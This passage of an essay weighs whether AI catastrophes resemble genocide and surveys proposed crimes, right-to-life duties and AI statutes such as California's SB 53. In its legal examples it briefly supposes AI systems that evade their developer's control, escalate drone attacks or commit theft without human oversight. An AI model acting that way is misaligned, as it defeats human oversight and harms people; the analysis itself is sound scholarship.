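The comparison also looks stronger for some AI catastrophes than for others. The last column below adds a case from the discussion of risk, in which a company's leaders release a system despite believing there is a serious chance it will kill everyone.

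| | Genocide | Pathogen case | Starvation case | Reckless release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | To destroy a group | To kill most people | To save money or do a job better | To make a useful product, aware that it could kill |
| Targeted group | National, ethnic, racial or religious | Humanity in general | None | None |
| Hostility | Usual | Likely, though some plotters might act from pity | Little or none | None |
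| Organisation | Usually a state or an armed group | A small conspiracy | Markets, with no one in charge | A company with a chain of command |
| Identifiable perpetrators | Leaders and direct killers | The plotters, if anyone catches them | Thousands of minor contributors | The executives who approve the release |
| Timing | Weeks to years | Weeks or months | Years, with deaths long after the main decisions | Possibly sudden, or never |
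| Scale | Thousands to millions of deaths | A billion deaths | A billion deaths | Everyone or no one |
| Avoidability | Leaders can stop giving orders | Plotters can abandon the plan | Requires many actors to change course together | The company can hold back, though a rival might not |

Mass murder doesn't require hostility toward the victims. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of omnicide by individuals, some of the killers want to end what they see as an endless cycle of human unhappiness. Killing people out of pity without asking them is still murder, and hardly anyone would judge the plotters less harshly because they meant well.

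The difference in avoidability matters more. A soldier who refuses to shoot a villager may save that villager's life, and the leaders of a genocide can end it by withdrawing their orders. In the starvation case, a firm that refuses to automate probably saves nobody, and the deaths don't result from an order that someone could withdraw. The reckless release is closer to genocide in this respect, because a few identifiable people in positions of authority could decide against it. It is also the only case in the table in which the decision may kill no one.

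### The case for the comparison

In *Genocide as a Category Mistake* (2023), the historian A. Dirk Moses asks what difference it makes to civilians, in the moment, whether the people killing them have genocidal or military aims. Moses is thinking of bombed cities, but the question applies equally to someone who starves because machines have taken the farmland, since victims lose as much whatever the intent, if any, behind their deaths.

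That supports a claim about how bad the outcome is. To show that somebody acted terribly, defenders of the comparison need a further argument, and they often use the example of a drunk driver. A man who drives drunk and runs over a child didn't want to hurt anyone, but few parents would accept that as an excuse. Defenders argue that if he can be gravely at fault without malice, so can a company that risks everyone's lives.

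The law partly supports this argument. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who kills recklessly, in circumstances that show extreme indifference to the value of human life, is guilty of murder. California has allowed murder charges against some drunk drivers since 1981. So someone who calls a reckless release potential mass murder isn't necessarily exaggerating. But the drunk driving example doesn't support a comparison with genocide, which requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part.

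The drunk-driving analogy is also not very close, because the driver could have taken a taxi and had no serious reason to drive, while AI developers do offer serious reasons. The analogy doesn't help to decide whether those reasons justify the risk, which is the question of proportion discussed under double effect. It also doesn't apply to the accountant in the starvation case, who is more like a sober driver in heavy traffic.

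A final argument for the comparison is that a harsher term may make people see that a catastrophe has human causes and that somebody could prevent it. "Accident" suggests bad luck, and "side effect" makes the harm sound routine. Lemkin coined "genocide" partly for this purpose, and the word had the effect he wanted.

But the word "genocide" loses some of its force if people apply it too widely. In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) object that the court's reasoning makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and they doubt that this will strengthen the Genocide Convention's protections. The judges were dealing with an army that burned villages and killed their inhabitants. Applying the word to people who contribute to a diffuse harm by buying accounting software would stretch it much further.

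### Transferred intent

Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if it began with any intent to kill. They say that under the criminal law doctrine of transferred intent, a single murder that leads to mass killing as collateral damage counts as mass murder.

The ordinary doctrine of transferred intent is narrower. If a gunman shoots at one person and kills another, the law treats him as though he had meant to kill the person who died. This seems fair, because he acted as a murderer does and only missed his target. The Model Penal Code reaches the same result, but when the harm is greater than the killer planned, it requires the harm to be of the same kind and not "too remote or accidental" to bear on his guilt.

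Gavrilo Princip intentionally killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in 1914. The assassination helped start a war in which millions died, but nobody thinks Princip murdered those millions. Too many other people made decisions in between, and he could hardly have foreseen the result.

Critch and Tsimerman most need the doctrine of transferred intent in their drone war story. The leaders set their fleets to attack anyone who crosses a line partly to look tough in negotiations, and they may have hoped that the threat alone would be enough. At most they intended to kill whoever crossed the line, and most of the deaths resulted from the reactions of other governments' machines. If the leaders could see that the system was likely to escalate, they were reckless about those deaths, which is already a serious charge. Transferring their original intent adds little to it, and could make a leader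 who took every reasonable precaution look as guilty as one who took none.

Transferred intent also cannot turn killing into genocide. It can apply an intention to kill one person to the killing of another, but wanting to kill particular enemies is different from wanting to destroy a people, however many bystanders die by accident.

The rule is more defensible as a way of sorting scenarios, because the precautions needed to prevent a chain of events depend on how it begins. An armed threat calls for different precautions from a purchase order. But the category "intentional" then includes people who deserve very different amounts of blame.

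### Mass death in colonial Australia

The British government that sent the first convicts to Australia in 1787 had no plan to exterminate anyone. The first governor, Arthur Phillip, had instructions to see that the colonists treated the Aboriginal people kindly. Most of the deaths that followed came from disease, malnutrition, alcohol, falling birth rates and increased fighting between Aboriginal groups. Yet once Europeans had decided to occupy the land and farm it, the destruction of Aboriginal society was inevitable, according to Moses (2000), in *An antipodean genocide?*

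The spread of sheep farming in Australia is the closest historical parallel to the starvation case. In 1822 Britain cut its duty on Australian wool to a sixth of the duty on German wool, and over the following years sheep farms spread across land where Aboriginal people had hunted and gathered food. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, solar panels replace farms because the panels earn more. In both cases, people lose access to food because somebody found a more profitable use for the land.

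Historians disagree about whether to call the Australian case genocide. Tony Barta argued that Australians live in objective "relations of genocide" with Aboriginal people, because they occupy land whose original owners were bound to die under the terms of the settlement. He admitted that on this analysis perhaps nobody is directly responsible for the deaths. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, distinguishes genocide from a "logic of elimination", which works to dissolve native societies and build a new one on their land. This logic has sometimes become genocidal. Wolfe's best-known line is that invasion is "a structure not an event". *A Structure, Not an Event* explains that he suggested the term "structural genocide" to connect mass killing with removal from the land and forced assimilation. Barta and Wolfe both imply that the processes they describe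 still operate in Australia, a view that *Political economy of genocide in Australia* calls a distinct minority opinion.

In an article of 2000, Moses faults Barta for avoiding the question of intention. Moses argues that genocide is the murder of a group, so the manslaughter or accidental death of a group must be something else, and talk of "negligent" genocide is a mistake. But Moses also denies that the colonists' initial good intentions settle the question, because intentions can change. As the sheep farms spread, Aboriginal people resisted, settlers demanded protection, and some settlers came to favour extermination. Officials under pressure from them were prepared to consider it. Nobody had this intent in 1787, but it formed later, when Aboriginal people stood in the way of something the colonists were unwilling to give up.

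This seems a better guide to the starvation case than calling it genocide from the start or innocent throughout. Suppose a hungry crowd tries to seize a solar farm, and an official who has never wished anyone harm orders police robots to shoot. From then on, somebody intends to kill. If the official decides that the trouble will end only when a particular people is gone, the killing may become genocide. The Prindle Institute's *The Question of Genocide in Australian History* describes an earlier stage, when a government doesn't aim at the deaths but fails to stop the activities that cause them. By then the government knows what is happening, so it can no longer claim to be making an honest mistake.

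The parallel isn't perfect. The British took land from people they believed to be savages, without payment and often by force. In the starvation case, many of the victims helped build the system that starves them, and nobody regards them as inferior, at least at first.

By 2023 Moses had turned to criticising the concept of genocide itself. Moses argues that treating genocide as the "crime of crimes" makes deaths from bombing, blockades and sanctions seem less serious, and lets governments escape the worst condemnation by pleading military necessity. Moses traces most mass violence against civilians to the pursuit of "permanent security", a state's attempt to make itself invulnerable to future threats as well as present ones. The governments in the drone war are doing this. The criticism also applies to some writers on AI, who accept the idea that mass death matters less under any other name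 when they call an accidental catastrophe "genocide" so that people will take it seriously.

### Omnicide without a culprit

In *Omnicide*, written during the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020, the sociologist Danielle Celermajer uses the word to mean the killing of everything, including animals, forests and rivers, whereas Critch and Tsimerman apply it only to humans. She thinks it was a serious mistake for genocide law to require specific intent. Nobody set out to kill the 500 million wild animals believed to have died in the first month of the fires, but she insists that many people share responsibility for their deaths.

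That responsibility is "various and layered". It includes politicians who refused to meet fire chiefs and approved new coal mines, media owners who spread denial of climate science, and banks that finance fossil fuels. It also includes, further down, consumers attached to comfortable lives and citizens who can't be bothered to inform themselves. Celermajer recalls Bob Dylan's song about Davey Moore, a boxer who died after a fight. In the song, the manager, the crowd, the gambler and Moore's opponent all deny killing him, and each says, truthfully, that they were only doing what they normally do.

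The list applies easily to AI. Ministers who refuse to meet safety researchers could take the place of the politicians who wouldn't meet the fire chiefs, and investors who pay for data centres could take the place of the banks. The list leaves room for wrongdoers in a harm that nobody planned. But Celermajer also calls omnicide the gravest of all crimes, for which the guilty must answer, and it is hard to see how someone could be guilty of that by failing to read the news. The politician who turned the fire chiefs away ignored a specific warning from people whose job was to give it. Most consumers did nothing like that, so using one word for both would understate the politician's guilt.

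### An accusation about Gaza

In colonial Australia, mass death began without an intent to kill. By contrast, Radeljić (2026) alleges in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* that Israel is committing genocide against the Palestinians, and that AI helps it deny any intent to do so. The article cites reports that the Israeli military used systems called Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? to generate lists of targets. Radeljić argues that when a strike kills civilians, responsibility is split between the algorithm's designers, the engineers who supplied the data, the officers and the politicians. None of them is fully responsible for the decision, and the state can blame a computing error.

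Israel denies committing genocide, and its military has said that such systems only assist human analysts. South Africa has accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice, which has not yet ruled. allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026) reports that Israel's next submission is due in May 2029. The Jerusalem Post's *ICJ ruling on Myanmar genocide raises new legal challenges for Israel* suggests that the court's Myanmar judgment could complicate Israel's defence.

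Some of the article's evidence is imprecise. It lists Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, and the spyware Pegasus among systems that reportedly choose targets. It also concedes that military secrecy makes it hard to trace a civilian's death to an algorithm's decision. Its central concept can also be read in two ways. If leaders use AI to hide their intentions, those intentions exist, and investigators should look for them in orders, error rates that commanders accepted, and rules about how many civilians a strike may kill. But Radeljić also suggests that genocidal violence might emerge from engineered systems without depending on anyone's intention, which is closer to Barta's position and open to the same objection.

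The argument about dispersal can be right even if the charge of genocide is wrong. A long chain of engineers and officers looks much the same from outside whether nobody meant to kill or someone did and arranged the chain to avoid being caught. Anyone told that an AI catastrophe had no clear agent has reason to ask who set the system up that way and whether the lack of a clear agent was convenient for them.

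### How the comparison misleads

Comparing most AI catastrophes to genocide misrepresents people's motives, and those motives affect how a catastrophe can be prevented. Stopping a genocidal leader usually means removing him from power or depriving him of weapons, because he already knows that his plan will kill people and wants it to. A developer who doesn't want anyone to die might respond to better evidence of the danger, or to an agreement that also binds competitors. Treating that developer as a secret mass murderer loses the chance to persuade them.

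The comparison with genocide also encourages people to look for a villain when there may not be one. If the police arrested every AI executive halfway through the starvation case, other managers would take their jobs and firms would go on automating for the same reasons. Someone who expects a catastrophe to look like a massacre may not recognise one in which wages fall for ten years and farms close one at a time. By the time the deaths are obvious, people may have lost any means of changing course.

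The comparison's most dangerous consequence is that it might seem to permit violence. Many people admire the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944, and a reader who takes the comparison literally could decide that AI researchers deserve to be killed too. Killing them would be wrong even if AI is as dangerous as its fiercest critics believe. Violence in defence of others can be justified only if it is necessary and likely to work. Killing an engineer would not stop a company, let alone an industry with competitors in several countries, and it would discredit the people trying to slow AI down lawfully. A person working on a risky technology, perhaps to make it safer, has also done nothing to forfeit their right not to be attacked.

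Someone who uses the comparison might reply that they oppose violence and can't control what others do with their words. That is fair up to a point, and a true statement doesn't become false because a dangerous person repeats it. But "reckless with billions of lives" is just as severe a charge, describes motives more accurately, and doesn't suggest that the accused can't be reasoned with.

### Whether people are angrier at humans than at machines

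The argument for strong language assumes that people react too weakly to harm without a human villain. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies about hiring decisions that discriminated against women (*Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, 2023). Participants were less outraged when an algorithm made the decisions than when a person did, mainly because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable.

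It may be reasonable to feel less outrage when there is less malice. The judgement about liability is harder to defend, since the women lose the same jobs either way and the company chose the algorithm. Participants seem to have partly excused the employer because no bigot was involved.

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared people's reactions to humans and machines in dozens of scenarios. They found that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, and that people often judged machines more harshly for accidents that caused physical injuries. This suggests that a self-driving car that kills a child might provoke more anger than a careless driver who does the same, even if a biased hiring program provokes less anger than a biased manager.

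None of these experiments dealt with deaths on the scale of a society. A sudden catastrophe caused by one system might resemble the car accidents, and people could be furious. The starvation case looks more like the hiring studies, because the harm comes through ordinary business decisions and no one involved is prejudiced. If people do underreact to such cases, calling the firms genocidal might produce outrage, but it would invent a motive. It would be more honest to explain why a company can be at fault without a genocidal motive.

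Stories in which an AI decides to kill us could lead people to place less blame on those who built it. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo found that people who saw an AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it more for moral transgressions. There was also some evidence that they blamed the company involved less.

### Distraction from present harms

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that talk of a rogue AI takes attention away from people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They argued that the greatest dangers in the history of technology have come from people who used their control of it to gather wealth and power. They thought the industry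 leaders who signed were well placed to do the same, and that the regulations those leaders proposed would entrench them further. They added that AI was already doing harm and was sure to worsen inequality.

Ball made a related complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* in October 2026, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Hubinger's estimate had alarmed the public. Ball thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand. On this view, even a warning about extinction flatters the people who give it, because it implies that their genius makes AI so dangerous.

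Researchers can test whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which concerned them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence about readers but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and hear from many lobbyists.

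Ball may be right that the industry is vain, but its warnings could still be accurate. The idea also did not originate with the companies now selling AI, since Ball cites earlier warnings from Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking.

The objection of Lazar and colleagues depended partly on timing. They supposed that most of the signatories thought runaway AI was some way off, which was a reasonable guess in 2023. Three years later, some of the field's leading researchers say there is a high risk within three years, so it is harder to treat the danger as less urgent. Lazar and colleagues also wrote that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. Executives who now describe the danger as close have not yet explained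 why they shouldn't do this.

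## Laws against endangering humanity without intent to kill

Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, so endangering everyone without that intent is not genocide. National laws against reckless killing usually apply only once somebody has died, and no national court has authority over the whole world. Several lawyers and philosophers have proposed international crimes to cover such conduct. The proposals differ on what the accused must have intended or known, and on whether a court can act before a disaster happens.

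### Postericide

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes a crime called postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Climate change is one of the dangers she has in mind, but the definition could apply to any technology.

For McKinnon, humanity is *near extinction* when some mechanism is at work that would wipe people out if it continued. A tiny population wouldn't count if a benign AI reliably enabled people to keep reproducing. Our early ancestors, who may once have numbered only 2,000 to 5,000, would count because a single disease could have wiped them out, even if no such disease was coming.

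The *conduct* must be of a type fit to create such a mechanism or worsen an existing one. McKinnon expects that only organisations acting systematically, such as states and multinational companies, could do this. International courts convict individuals, so a prosecutor would have to link particular leaders to their organisation's conduct, as prosecutors in nearly all such trials already do.

The required *state of mind* is intention or recklessness; negligence isn't enough. A reckless defendant knows they have no right to impose the danger and imposes it anyway. According to McKinnon, every existing international crime requires intention, so allowing recklessness would be a departure, although it is common in national criminal law.

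She compares the offence to drunk driving. A prosecutor can convict a drunk driver by showing that the driver's blood alcohol was over the limit, without showing that this driver was likely to hit anyone on that road. Legislators set the limit by looking at how often drivers that drunk kill someone and deciding how much risk is acceptable. Likewise, a prosecutor in a postericide case would show that the defendant's conduct belonged to a dangerous type, whether or not it led to any deaths.

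Courts might not survive near extinction, which is a reason to make the endangerment itself a crime, but McKinnon still needs to explain why it is a matter for international criminal law. She argues from what near extinction would do to the people living through it. They would lose their security, which for her includes having food, health and freedom from violence now and being able to count on them in the future. She doesn't rely on the loss of humanity's future, because she doubts that international criminal law exists to protect things like the progress of knowledge. Someone who sees nothing bad about an empty world could therefore still support the offence.

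Larry May's theory of international crime would exclude postericide. He argues that a crime harms humanity as a whole only if the attackers choose their victims for belonging to some smaller group, such as a religion, and someone who endangers everybody doesn't choose victims that way. McKinnon thinks this is a weak part of his theory, and it is odd to say that an act doesn't harm humanity because it threatens all of it. She prefers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman's view that it is legitimate to apply international law whenever a state commits or permits widespread violations of basic rights.

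### Omnicide and ecocide

A separate proposal would create an international crime of omnicide, limited to the intentional destruction of humanity. The argument for it is that technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could soon allow many states, and even small groups, to end humanity on their own, and that neither genocide nor crimes against humanity properly describes such an act. In practice, a court could try people only for attempting or planning omnicide.

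The crime would cover a cult that wants everyone dead, but not a developer who hopes everyone will survive, however high the developer thinks the risk is. Legislators could add a lesser offence for taking a high risk of destroying humanity, just as manslaughter is a lesser offence than murder, but it would be very close to postericide.

Mackintosh (2021), in *200 Words to Save the Planet*, explains that existing international crimes don't cover most serious environmental damage. A panel of experts therefore drafted a new crime, ecocide, for the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. Under the proposed text, published in Stop Ecocide International's *Legal definition of ecocide drafted by Independent Expert Panel* (2021), a person commits ecocide by acting unlawfully or wantonly while knowing that there is a "substantial likelihood" of severe and either widespread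 or long-term environmental damage.

A person can commit ecocide without wanting the damage and, on this wording, without the damage occurring. This puts ecocide somewhere between omnicide and postericide. An older article, *The International Crime of Ecocide* (1996), drew a similar contrast between ecocide, which it treated as a wrong that could be unintentional, and another scholar's "geocide", the deliberate destruction of species.

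"Wanton" means with reckless disregard for damage that would clearly be excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. Mackintosh (2021) writes in *The ICC Should Recognize Ecocide as an International Crime* that this test is meant to separate lawful but reckless acts from projects that harm nature for a good reason, such as desperately needed housing. The drawback is that it gives a defence to any company that can plausibly promise large enough benefits.

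Lawyers still disagree about whether ecocide should be a separate crime. Rachel Killean, one of the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question*, criticises the panel's proposal but sees a benefit in a separate crime. Prosecutors would not have to prove a war, an attack on civilians or an intent to destroy a protected group, and the law would treat environmental destruction as a harm in its own right. Mehta (2026), in *Criminalising Catastrophe*, discusses a more recent rival proposal to add environmental destruction to the list of crimes against humanity. If that crime kept the usual requirement of an attack on civilians, it would lose much of the benefit Killean sees and would not cover harm that isn't directed at anyone.

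Ecocide is still only a proposed crime at the International Criminal Court, but some countries have begun to legislate against it. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* reports that a Belgian ecocide law came into force on 1 September 2026 and that Croatia's government sent a similar proposal to parliament later that month.

### A laboratory and a thousand firms

Suppose a laboratory announces that its next system has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, then builds and releases it. Suppose also that a thousand firms each replace a few employees with AI and together cause something like the starvation case. The table compares how the three offences would apply to the laboratory, the firms, and the plotters in the pathogen case.

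| Offence | The plotters | The laboratory | The thousand firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnicide | Yes, if they aim to kill everyone and not just most people | No | No |
| Postericide | Yes, if their virus could go on to threaten the species | Probably, if the risk is unjustified and its leaders know that | No |
| Ecocide | Not for a virus that harms only people | Doubtful | Hardly ever |

Postericide fits the laboratory's case best. The published estimate makes it hard for the leaders to deny knowing of the danger. They could still argue that they believed the risk was justified, perhaps because a more careless rival would otherwise have built the system first. Under McKinnon's definition of recklessness, a court might have to acquit anyone who sincerely believed this argument, even if the court found it unreasonable.

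An ecocide charge would face different problems. The panel's crime is about damage to the environment, and a system that kills every human might leave forests and oceans in better condition than before. The machines in Critch and Tsimerman's story about AI intent do consume the biosphere, but for the charge to apply, the laboratory's estimate would have to be about that kind of outcome. The judges would then have to decide whether one chance in ten is a "substantial likelihood", and whether the damage was clearly excessive compared with benefits that might include curing most diseases.

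None of the offences covers the thousand firms. No firm wants humanity destroyed or does anything that would threaten the species by itself, and few would know what their purchases were leading to. McKinnon accepts this result. She says that ordinary people going about their daily lives have done nothing wrong by adding to climate change, and she reserves her offence for agents with far more influence. A firm that buys accounting software seems closer to the ordinary person. One of the offences might cover a government that knew where automation was heading and forced it on everyone, or the official who turns over a region's last farmland to solar panels knowing that people will die.

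### Problems with prosecution

Even the laboratory would be difficult to prosecute. The International Criminal Court can't try companies, so the prosecutor would have to choose among executives, directors and researchers who each controlled part of the decision. The chief executive who approved the release would be the obvious defendant, but a board might have approved the strategy years earlier. The United States and China, where most leading AI companies are based, also haven't joined the court.

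Proving the risk would be harder still. Legislators can set a blood alcohol limit because they have data from thousands of drunk-driving crashes, but no comparable data exist for human extinction caused by advanced AI. A laboratory's published estimate is evidence of what it believed, but the estimate may be wrong, and defence experts would say so. Legislators could avoid some of this difficulty by defining the dangerous type of conduct more concretely, for instance as training a system above a certain level of ability without an approved method of controlling it. A prosecutor would then only have to prove that the company lacked approval. But a regulator would have to decide which methods to approve, and most of the protection would come from the regulator.

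It's also uncertain whether the threat of prison would deter anyone. Executives who are prepared to risk their own deaths may not be very frightened of a trial. But someone who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe also believes there is a 90% chance of surviving to face trial. An offence of creating the danger would give that person a reason to stop, whereas an offence that applied only after the catastrophe would not.

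McKinnon raises a more serious worry, that powerful people engaged in postericide might try hard to hide it and so make the danger worse. The laboratory in the example is easy to charge because it was honest. If prosecutors treated its estimate as a confession, its competitors would stop making estimates or have lawyers edit them. Any such criminal law would need strong duties to investigate and disclose risks, so that companies couldn't protect themselves by staying ignorant or silent.

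### The right to life

A government can act against a danger without finding anyone guilty of causing it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life combined with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when harm might be irreversible.

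The right to life forbids states to kill people arbitrarily, but it also requires them to protect people from threats to their lives. Private companies have no such obligations under international human rights law, so Druzin and colleagues place the duty on the states that could regulate them. Several features of the duty make it suitable for catastrophes without a clear agent:

- The threat doesn't have to come from a person. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster, and the UN Human Rights Committee includes disease, widespread hunger and extreme poverty among the conditions that call for action.
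- The victims can be abroad. A state can be responsible for threats that start on its territory and harm people elsewhere.
- The threat doesn't have to be immediate. The Committee's guidance of 2019 covers "reasonably foreseeable" threats and says that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies.

States may choose how to fulfil the duty, but they must at least keep assessing the danger and pass laws to reduce it. For dangerous activities, courts have required rules on licensing, operation and supervision. The duty would cover the laboratory, and it's the only legal idea discussed so far that might also cover the thousand firms. If a government could foresee mass hunger, it would have to act even if no firm had done anything wrong.

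The argument is weakest where it moves from environmental law to AI. The Committee explicitly endorses precaution in relation to environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues extend it to AI, arguing that the right would otherwise do little against grave but uncertain dangers. That is a reasonable argument about what the law should be, but a court could decline to extend precaution to AI. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), which they cite, the Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait Islanders over the next 10 to 15 years and did not find that Australia had violated their right to life. In cases about police protection, the European Court has required a "real and immediate" risk, which is a much stricter test.

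Precaution also has stronger and weaker versions. The strong version, which Druzin and colleagues favour for AI, requires developers to show that a product is safe before they sell it. This is plausible for a licence, but it couldn't work in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove guilt. The weaker version only allows states to regulate before the evidence is complete. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice refused to infer from precaution that the burden of proof is reversed, so the strong version is far from settled.

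Critics such as John McGinnis object that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks speculative, so regulation would sacrifice too much. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can work out. In those cases, Sunstein would have regulators choose the cheapest effective protection. This answers the claim that uncertainty is a reason to do nothing, but Druzin and colleagues leave it to others to show which measures would be effective.

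Enforcement would also be difficult. The United States has ratified the main treaty on the right to life, but its courts don't apply it directly, and China has signed but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right also binds states as customary law, though customary law gives citizens few places to bring a complaint.

### Fifty people, one incident

The laws that some governments have passed are much less ambitious. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced AI will contribute materially to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than a billion dollars is damaged or lost. The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the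 AI does at least one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a higher threshold of 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators later replaced that threshold with California's definition, including its reference to a single incident, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has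 also passed a law on advanced AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is broader and sets no minimum number of victims. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

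| | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations creates a presumption that the model is covered |
| Amount of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | No fixed number |
| Must come from a single incident | Yes | No |
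| Main duties of the largest developers | Publish a safety framework, report on risks and report serious incidents | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |

The American threshold is low compared with the disasters philosophers usually discuss. A bad train crash could exceed it, but a famine that kills a billion people might not count, partly because of the words "single incident". Suppose an AI system, acting without human oversight, steals $1,500 from each of a million people. The total is $1.5 billion, but the developer could argue that these were a million separate thefts, each far below the threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", under which the thefts would probably have counted together.

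Restoring the earlier wording still wouldn't cover the starvation case, because selling software that does an accountant's job isn't one of the three listed kinds of behaviour, and most of the thousand firms don't train advanced models. It would cover only part of Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe. If an advanced AI carried out the final cyberattack by itself, the attack could count as a single incident, but the years of lost jobs and disinformation that left society unable to recover would not. Both states also exclude risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which could include some of the military decisions in the drone war story.

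These laws would do little to stop the laboratory that publishes a high estimate and continues. They mainly require developers to disclose what they know, and both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An honest laboratory with a published safety framework could comply and still release its system. The laws do make dangers harder to hide, and concealment is the problem McKinnon foresaw with criminal penalties. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators wanted to go further, with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

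Druzin and colleagues complain that the European Act doesn't directly address extinction. The Act's preamble does mention problems of human control and models that copy themselves, and its definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include a slow loss of jobs or of democratic control. But only the companies that provide the most capable models must assess and reduce that risk, not the many firms that use them. Each provider could also say, perhaps truthfully, that withdrawing its model would change almost nothing, because its customers would switch to another.

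## When no single contribution makes a difference

AI providers aren't the only ones who can say that holding back would change almost nothing. A firm that automates can point to hundreds of others doing the same, and an engineer can point to the next applicant for the job. Such excuses seem to clear everyone in the starvation case:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
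2. No single firm's decision to automate makes the famine worse, and neither does any single investment or job.
3. So nobody acts wrongly, although a billion people starve.

The first premise is close to consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act matter morally. Someone who believes in rights can reject the premise in some cases. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives the example of joining a group assault, which violates the victim's rights even if the others would have done just as much harm without the extra attacker. But a firm that buys accounting software doesn't obviously violate anyone's rights. Any objection to the purchase has to come from what happens when many firms do the same, so non-consequentialists face the puzzle too.

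### Torturers and bean thieves

Derek Parfit's best-known example of the puzzle has a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns the switch on a machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any one turn makes, but the thousand turns leave him in severe pain. In a second version, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

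Hardly anyone thinks the torturers' new method is morally acceptable. Parfit concluded, as quoted in the New Statesman, that "we must appeal to what the torturers together do". An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Many contributions to an AI catastrophe could be wrong for this reason. A data centre that takes over a few wheat fields raises the price of bread by too little for any shopper to notice, but ten thousand data centres could make bread unaffordable.

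It isn't obvious which acts belong to the set. If we add a stranger's sneeze to the torturers' button presses, the acts in the set still together cause severe pain, but the stranger has done nothing wrong. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that in Parfit's cases each act belongs to the set because it is causally connected to a specific harmful event, even if it doesn't make that event any worse. The data centre's purchase of the wheat fields is connected to the famine in this way.

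Another approach is to assign each contributor a share of the harm. The philosopher Jonathan Glover proposed it in a 1975 essay on the excuse "it makes no difference whether or not I do it" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals the lunch of one of a hundred villagers. A week later they have scruples about doing it again, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm. On this view, each bandit has done a hundredth of the damage to each villager.

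Glover doesn't extend this rule to sharp thresholds. If a candidate wins by thousands of votes, no single vote changed the result. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) objects to dividing up results in general. Suppose five people rescue 25 strangers when four would have been enough. Equal shares would credit the fifth rescuer with five lives, and could justify joining that rescue instead of saving someone else, who then dies.

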